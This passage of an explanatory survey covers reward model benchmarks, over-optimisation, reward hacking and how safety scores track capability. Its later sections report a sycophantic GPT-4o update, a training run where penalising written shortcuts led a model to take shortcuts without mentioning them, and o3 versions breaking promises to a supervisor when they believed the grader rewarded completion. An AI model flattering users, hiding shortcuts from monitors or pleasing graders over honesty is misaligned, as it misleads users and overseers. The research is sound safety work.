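The effect of the mismatch is clearer because some of the reward models differ in only one respect. Reward models 2, 13 and 14 used the same preference data and training settings, but number 2 came from a Tulu model and the other two from Llama Instruct. The two Llama-based reward models scored more than 4 points higher than number 2 on the benchmark and about 2 points higher in best-of-N, but the models trained with them using PPO scored about 5 points lower than the one trained with number 2. A developer who switched from number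 2 to number 13 because of its benchmark score would have lost nearly all the benefit of training.

Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but that similarity was not enough to prevent a drop in the PPO result. Changing the preference data caused a smaller drop. Reward model 17 differs from reward model 2 only in leaving out the Tulu preference data, and its PPO result was 1.9 points lower.

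Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker drift penalty and again found a gap. The gap also appears with benchmarks other than theirs. For the same 14 reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlate with PPO results at −0.81, and scores on RM-Bench at −0.72. Across all 17 reward models, the three benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.96 or more. This strong agreement was not evidence that any of the benchmarks predicted the outcome of training.

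The reason lineage matters so much is less clear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to give somewhat higher scores to answers from their own base model, but they didn't show that this causes the poor PPO results. Best-of-N might hide the problem because it only chooses among answers the starting model already writes, while PPO moves the model towards answers the reward model may score wrongly.

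We shouldn't treat the correlation of −0.72 as a general property of the benchmark. Its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to −0.31 if we treat the 14 reward models as independent, but they come from a few families, and the correlation depends on how many of each the researchers happened to include. It would have been closer to zero with more matched and fewer mismatched reward models.

The benchmark was useful for spotting bad reward models. Its scores correlated with PPO results at 0.88 across the 12 matched models, including the three poor ones. Malik and colleagues conclude that a decent score is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise developers to apply the recipe behind a leaderboard's top reward model to their own model, rather than download the top reward model itself.

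### An earlier experiment with a known standard

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had already asked whether accuracy predicts the results of training. Since nobody has a formula for human preferences, they created an artificial standard. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the "gold" standard and the other nine as its proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

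For each pair, they compared two language models, one optimised for the gold standard and one for the proxy. If the first gains 10 points on the gold standard and the second gains 6, the proxy delivers 60% of the possible gain. They call the missing part policy regret. The Pearson correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

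These correlations are positive, unlike those for the 14 reward models above, and the design probably explains much of the difference. The reward models and the language model that Wen and colleagues optimised all came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so they shared a lineage, and the reward models differed mainly in the amount of label noise. Malik and colleagues' 12 matched reward models, three of them trained on flipped labels, come closest to this design and also show a positive correlation. The 90 pairs provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would, because they reuse the same ten reward models.

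The gap between the two methods was larger on particular kinds of prompt. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect each other during PPO because training on each kind changes the same model. Rewriting the benchmark prompts also weakened the correlation with PPO results more than the correlation with best-of-N results.

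### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be bad for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low variance in the reward model's scores across the answers the language model actually writes.

Suppose a language model writes two answers to a question, each half the time. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. In a simplified version of training, the push on each answer is its probability multiplied by its score minus the average score. For the better answer, that is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 with the first reward model and 0.5 × (0.51 − 0.5) = 0.005 with the second. The second push is in the right direction but 50 times weaker.

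Developers can rescale the scores, and Razin and colleagues did so in their experiments to make the comparison fair. But rescaling doesn't help if most of the variation in a reward model's scores comes from answers that the language model hardly ever writes. The scores then vary a lot on a benchmark but very little in training, so a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another.

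Razin and colleagues proved that, whatever the reward model's accuracy, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this lower bound rises tenfold. In best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the scores matters. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

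The experiments testing the theory used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and took a high-quality reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgement. They compared seven sources of reward: five ordinary reward models, the true reward itself, and a version of the true reward with the same rankings but compressed scores. The ordinary reward models correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of the language model's own answer pairs. The compressed version ranked all of them correctly, but training with it was slower. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the ordinary reward models even raised the true reward faster than training with the true reward itself.

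After one pass, the six reward models (the five ordinary ones and the compressed version) gave these correlations with the gain in true reward:

| Property of the reward source | Pearson correlation with the true gain |
|---|---|
| Variance of the scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

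The negative correlations for accuracy partly reflect the design, since the researchers chose to include a source with perfect accuracy and low variance. With only six reward models, even the correlation of 0.83 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.98. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell, which is a form of over-optimisation. In a second experiment, with publicly downloadable reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain on its own scores but not the largest gain in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

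Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes help. In one example, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. If the language model writes the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training on the true values first makes the mediocre answer even more common, and the model can keep writing it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer as −1, the language model moves straight to the best one.

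Shang and colleagues used this idea to correct the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answers all score below the language model's current average, since training will make such answers rarer anyway. They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The corrected measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But in the main experiments, no version of accuracy reached a rank correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. These reward models covered a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, so a narrow range of scores can't explain the weak correlations.

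### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

Two reward models with the same accuracy can reward different things, such as length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to make the trained model's answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable and led to better results on a chat test. A higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better result on that test.

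Some newer reward models make such differences easier to detect because they write out a rationale before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. But when the researchers used each to train the same language model, that model's test results kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B, although the reward rose in both cases.

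The rationales explain some of this. In one example, a person describes a presentation that went terribly, and the reward model correctly chooses the more sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that reply's bulleted list. A language model trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each rationale with a reference rationale. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a rationale that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

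They then gave credit only when both the verdict and the rationale were right. Across the reward models they tested, this stricter score predicted the trained model's average result far better:

| Benchmark | Correlation for verdict accuracy | Correlation for verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The correlations seem to rest on only seven reward models, and RRM-32B accounts for much of the difference. Calculated from the full results that Lai and colleagues list for the other six, the correlations for verdict accuracy are 0.81 on HelpSteer3 and 0.66 and 0.65 on the other two benchmarks. For the stricter score, they are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. The stricter score is still ahead on all three, but with only six reward models, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. However, excluding RRM-32B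 also removes the kind of collapse that developers most need to predict.

Lai and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence because it deliberately varies the rationales. They trained one pair of reward models from Qwen3-8B, rewarding the first for correct verdicts only and the second for correct verdicts with matching rationales. The two had nearly the same verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 (72.9% and 73.1%), but the second did better on the stricter score (47.8% against 40.4%). The language model trained with the second reward model averaged 59.7 on eight tests, and the one trained with the first averaged 57.6. With reward models built from Qwen3-14B, the corresponding averages were 61.7 and 59.4.

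Smaller changes in the stricter score were less informative. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B for correct verdicts only, its stricter score on HelpSteer3 fell by 4.4 points, yet the language model trained with it did 0.3 points better than one trained with the original Qwen3-14B. The method also relies on Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference rationales and to compare them. Its comparisons matched human annotators' well, but the researchers checked only 53 cases, all from one reward model.

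### Preferences that differ between people

A benchmark may also predict trained behaviour badly because it measures general quality when the developer wants something more specific. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for reward models that have to satisfy individual users. Each pair contains two well-written answers, only one of which covers what the user wanted. The best reward model chose that answer about 75% of the time.

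To test whether the benchmark predicts results, Ma and colleagues used six reward models for both best-of-N and PPO with a small language model. A larger model then judged whether the answers met each user's needs. The benchmark's rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. For two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences, the correlations were at most 0.09 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a language model, which is hard to reconcile with correlations this low.

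The weak link here is the first one, between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N performance. The best-of-N and PPO rankings of the six reward models are almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.94, whereas the correlation between best-of-N and PPO performance was negative among Malik and colleagues' 14 reward models. A developer working on personal preferences might therefore learn more from a best-of-N trial, which takes little compute, than from the benchmark, at least with reward models like these six.

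Even so, the two methods can differ greatly in how much they help. InternLM2-20B ranked last among the reward models under both methods, but best-of-N with it raised the language model's average score from 0.136 to 0.179, while PPO lowered it to 0.077. The researchers had set the drift penalty to zero, which may have contributed to the drop.

One reward model accounts for most of the disagreement with the benchmark. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six, choosing correctly only about 54% of the time, yet it came second in both best-of-N and PPO. Without it, the benchmark's rank correlations would be 0.70 with best-of-N and 0.90 with PPO. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs in each subject area, so the accuracy figures are quite precise. But the correlation is based on only six reward models. To learn whether InternLM2-1.8B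 is a rare exception or a common kind of failure, the researchers would have to repeat the training with many more reward models, because testing the same six on more pairs would not show this.

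## What optimising a proxy does to its correlation with the target

Testing a reward model on thousands of extra pairs gives a developer a better estimate of its accuracy on existing answers. Selection and training then favour the highest-scoring answers, which may have been rare or absent when the correlation was measured. The target may rise less than the proxy, stop rising or fall, depending on how strongly the developer optimises the proxy and what mistakes the proxy makes.

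### The best of sixteen

In the mildest case, optimising a proxy doesn't change its relation to the target. Suppose the proxy and target scores of a model's answers to a question are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and a straight line relates them, with equal scatter around it. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages and their correlation is r, answers with a proxy score of x have an average target score of r times x. The highest proxy score among 16 random answers averages 1.77, so picking that answer (best-of-16) gives an average target score of 1.77r. With a correlation of 0.8, that is a gain of 1.41 standard deviations.

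Now suppose nobody has measured r, and the developer knows only that each link in a two-link chain has a correlation of 0.5. The end-to-end correlation can be anything from −0.5 to 1.

| End-to-end correlation | Average target gain, best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top of the range) | +1.77 | +3.24 |
| 0.25 (product of the links) | +0.44 | +0.81 |
| −0.5 (bottom of the range) | −0.88 | −1.62 |

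Picking an answer at random gives an average of 0 in every row. Harder selection multiplies the effect of the correlation, whether positive or negative, so a developer who optimises hard has more to lose from not knowing its sign.

Even when selection works, the correlation between proxy and target is lower among the selected answers. If it is 0.8 among all answers, range restriction lowers it to about 0.6 among the winners of many best-of-16 rounds, although the reward model is no less accurate.

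Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call the mild case regressional Goodhart and model the proxy as the target plus independent noise. If the target and the noise have equal variance, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy will average 1 point above on the target. The developer gains less than the proxy score suggests, but with normal noise, harder selection never lowers the expected target, so a fall in the target must have another cause.

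### Rare errors that win

The proxy may occasionally be wrong by a huge amount. In an invented example, a reward model scores almost every answer exactly right, but one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault that adds between 10 and 100 standard deviations to its score, uniformly at random and regardless of the answer's quality. The correlation between score and quality across all answers is 0.85.

| Answers sampled | Chance that a faulty answer wins | Average target gain | Gain if scores were jointly normal with r = 0.85 |
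|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1 | 3.7 |

A check on 500 random answers would miss the fault 95% of the time and report a perfect correlation.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out the general theory. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. Suppose the error is independent of the target and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's. If we then keep only answers above some proxy score and raise that threshold, their average target score eventually falls back to the average for all answers. The highest proxy scores come almost entirely from errors. With sufficiently light-tailed errors, and no upper limit on the target, the average target score keeps rising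 instead. (Strictly, a heavy tail has no end. Kwa and colleagues count a reward model with a finite range as heavy-tailed if its scores get large enough and follow such a distribution within that range.)

The KL penalty that developers use to limit drift may not help. Suppose an error of 1,000 points occurs once in a million answers. A model that makes it once in 100 answers raises its average reward by about 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If an error of a million points occurs once in a trillion answers, a model that makes it once in 100,000 answers also gains about 10 points, at a divergence of only 0.00015. The target barely changes in either case, because nearly all answers stay the same. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors a model can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. They don't claim that training would necessarily find such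 a model.

They also looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. The rewards Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for text with an unusually high reward, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

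This is reassuring about those two models, at least for errors that such a search can find. It is weaker evidence about errors in general, because the researchers measured the distribution of rewards and had no true target values to subtract from them. Their favourable theorems also assume that errors are independent of the target, which they think is probably false in practice.

### Where the correlation was never measured

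Errors can also grow because the answers change. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer ones were always better. Training against it makes answers longer, and the reward keeps rising even after extra length stops helping. They call this extremal Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, informative answers happened to be longer but length didn't improve them, so adding words raises the reward without adding information.

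*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this change. The base policy is the system's behaviour before optimisation, or some other reference such as typical human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

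One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The optimised cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps, so this behaviour had almost no effect on the original correlation.

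Under this definition, a reward that was never correlated with the target isn't a proxy, and an optimised policy that improves only a little on the base policy isn't hacking, although people might loosely call either case hacking. The definition also allows the proxy and target to differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

Laidlaw and colleagues then proved how much true improvement is certain:

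gain on the target ≥ {gain on the proxy − √[(1 − r²) × χ²]} / r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the target must rise by at least 0.19. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so hacking is possible. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the target and a remainder, much as the derivation of the guaranteed range for two links does.

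Their remedy is to subtract a χ² penalty during training. Each time the trained system does something that it now does 1,000 times as often as before, it contributes about 1,000 to χ², but only about 7, the logarithm of 1,000, to the KL divergence used in the usual penalty. The χ² penalty also covers the situations the system reaches, while the usual KL penalty covers only its choices in each one. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes similar choices to the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

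They tested penalties in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
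| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, optimisation lowered the true reward below the base policy's in all five environments, even though the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward at the start. The alternative penalty helped most in the insulin environment, where the usual penalty did not improve on the base policy. For the chatbot, where each conversation is a single answer, the two penalties differ only in how they measure distance, and their results differ by less than the variation between runs.

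These results use the best strength for each kind of penalty, judged by the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. The theory suggests a value based on r, but r is itself a correlation with the target, which someone has to measure.

### The curves of over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 series to measure how the target rises and then falls. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

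As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning (PPO): gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues interpret α as including the loss to ordinary noise, and β as mostly reflecting answers unlike those the proxy learned from. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall back to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers.

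The best-of-N formula, chosen using samples of up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Bigger proxies and more training data both raised the peak gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

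*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, though a quadratic in d fits about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

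Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, training amounts to picking the best of many random draws from a normal distribution using a limited number of comparisons. The achievable gain then grows roughly with:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

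where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. This agrees with the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, which is roughly proportional to √K. It adds a ceiling set by the data. Past that ceiling, allowing more divergence brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the ceiling very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

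To test the rule, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score each proxy could reach closely followed √(ln M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. A rule based on ln M fit nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model with PPO. Like Gao and colleagues' experiments, they used a reward model instead of people as the gold standard.

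### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, automated evaluations, which the company treats as a proxy for usefulness, generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

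The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

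The A/B tests also used thumbs-up ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to please users in the moment would probably do well on these measures whether or not it was good for them, so the tests weren't an independent check on the reward, even though they involved real users. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

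### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem. In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for shortcuts in one training run had accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that shortcut-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

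Judged by the reasoning alone, the problem would have seemed to shrink by more than half. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the features associated with them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

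### Learning what the grader wants

Gao and colleagues expected a further failure, adversarial Goodhart, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak for it and warned that their curves might not hold once it appeared. Some newer models reason explicitly about how to satisfy whatever is scoring them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested how far beliefs about what the scorer rewards drive behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3. These versions were saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

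Ordinary tests can't settle this, because a model that follows its developers' intentions behaves the same as one that follows the grader whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

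| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version behaved much more honestly than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honestly when it believed the opposite. Measuring the promise-keeping rate in only one condition could therefore badly mislead an evaluator about the other. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training, though by different amounts on different tasks. When the documents put other parties in conflict, with no grader involved, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training.

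The results don't apply directly to the released o3, which had safety training, but they suggest that optimisation can weaken the link between test behaviour and behaviour elsewhere even if the test stays the same. A model that tries to please graders may score well on an alignment test for that reason, and its score is then weak evidence of what it would do with no grader, or with one that is easy to fool.

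### Keeping the gain

Weak selection is often harmless. In the faulty reward model example, errors that ruined best-of-100,000 had almost no effect on best-of-16. Capping the reward also helps when the danger comes from enormous errors. If the developer caps that model's scores at 3 standard deviations and picks at random among the answers that reach the cap, best-of-100,000 gains about 3.1 on the target instead of 0.1, because good answers at the cap far outnumber faulty ones. A cap doesn't help if moderate scores are also wrong, as when the reward model scores answers higher just for being long.

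Developers can protect against more kinds of error by measuring the target again during training, using fresh human judgements to update the reward model. Under Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the final gain. The added gain recovers some of the loss from unfamiliar answers but none of the loss from ordinary noise. This figure is calculated from their curves, not measured in an experiment, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

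Developers can also use the proxy only to make a shortlist. Suppose it picks the top 16 of 1,000 answers and people, whose judgement we treat as the target, choose the best of those. With the two links of 0.5 from the start of this section:

| End-to-end correlation | Proxy picks the winner | People choose from the proxy's top 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (product of the links) | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| −0.5 (bottom of the range) | −1.6 | +0.3 |

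Having judges choose among 16 answers turns the worst case into a small gain and nearly triples the gain in the ordinary case. But the judges must be able to recognise the target. If they prefer flattery, as some ChatGPT users did, their final choice also selects on a proxy.

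## What comparisons across models show about capability and safety scores

Different capability benchmarks tend to rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A mathematics test therefore predicts a model's rank in coding almost as well as another coding test does. Part of this agreement comes from pooling models released years apart.

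### One ability behind many tests

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which models differ most, the second is the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Epoch AI found one large component, which it calls general capability, and a second that was only borderline significant. The rest were about as large as components in random data. Models that scored high on the second component looked good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics.

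The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this finding into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks and gives models more credit for doing well on harder ones. The statistical method, explained in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates a single capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so the index can compare models released years apart. Its rank correlations with the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, though these are high partly because the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

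Chains among capability benchmarks usually hold because the benchmarks measure a shared ability. Suppose each score combines that ability with a part unique to the benchmark, and the unique parts are uncorrelated. If benchmarks X, Y and Z correlate with the shared ability at x, y and z, then X and Y correlate at xy, Y and Z at yz, and X and Z at xz. Multiplying the first two correlations gives xy²z, which underestimates the correlation between X and Z unless Y measures the ability perfectly.

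When x, y and z are all 0.854, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.73. Two correlations of 0.73 guarantee only that the third is between 0.07 and 1. Their product is 0.53, but the third correlation is actually 0.73. In a chain of ten such benchmarks, the first and last would also correlate at 0.73.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the benchmarks are more strongly related than current reporting practice suggests.

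None of this shows how the shared ability relates to a target outside the set of benchmarks. Novices' success in a laboratory, for example, might rise steeply with that ability, barely change with it, or depend mostly on something the benchmarks don't test. Adding a hundred more benchmarks would improve the estimate of general capability but wouldn't rule out any of these possibilities.

### Safety scores that follow capability

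Safety benchmarks are meant to measure something other than capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance, as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. They counted any correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average.

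| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers an AI judge prefers | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
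| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The table includes QuALITY because researchers use it in experiments on supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

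Small differences in design could greatly change a test's correlation with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions where the text settles the answer and some ambiguous ones where it doesn't give enough information. Scores correlated with capability at −0.37 on the ambiguous questions and 0.77 on the others. Of two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and the other at 0.20. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so it mostly ranks models by accuracy.

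If a safety score correlates highly with capability, a developer could raise it just by training a larger model. The property the test measures may still be important, and more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. A low correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is good, since random scores would have one too.

Ren and colleagues consider the WMDP benchmark safe from safetywashing because more capable models get worse scores on it. A worse score means more hazardous knowledge, so hazardous knowledge correlates with general capability at 0.88. A test of hazardous knowledge would therefore rank models in nearly the same order as an ordinary science exam, and its correlation with real danger would be hard to distinguish from general capability's.

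### Does the benchmark or the history of models explain it?

These correlations may reflect how developers have built models so far rather than what the benchmarks measure. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have put more safety work into them. Safety scores would then rise with capability even if capability did nothing for safety. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the WMDP correlation could change sign even though the questions stayed the same. A researcher could also lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with unusual safety training.

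Among base models, which haven't yet been trained as chatbots, capability correlated with TruthfulQA at 0.70 and with the sycophancy score at −0.66. Developers do most of their safety training after this stage, so that training is unlikely to be the main explanation for the correlations on these two benchmarks.

The objection is stronger for behaviours that developers train directly, such as refusing harmful requests. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis as training techniques change. Their figures are now out of date, since the most capable models they tested were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B.

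### Harmful agents and incompetent ones

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured general knowledge with two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA. Knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Adding 19 models weakened the last correlation to −0.16, though the change was within the margin of error.

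The strongest link was between two safety tests, AgentHarm and a jailbreak test. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and the jailbreak test measures whether a model answers forbidden requests when the prompt is designed to get around its training. After controlling for knowledge, the two correlated at 0.72 across 19 models. The 95% interval, calculated by resampling whole developers, was 0.17 to 0.97.

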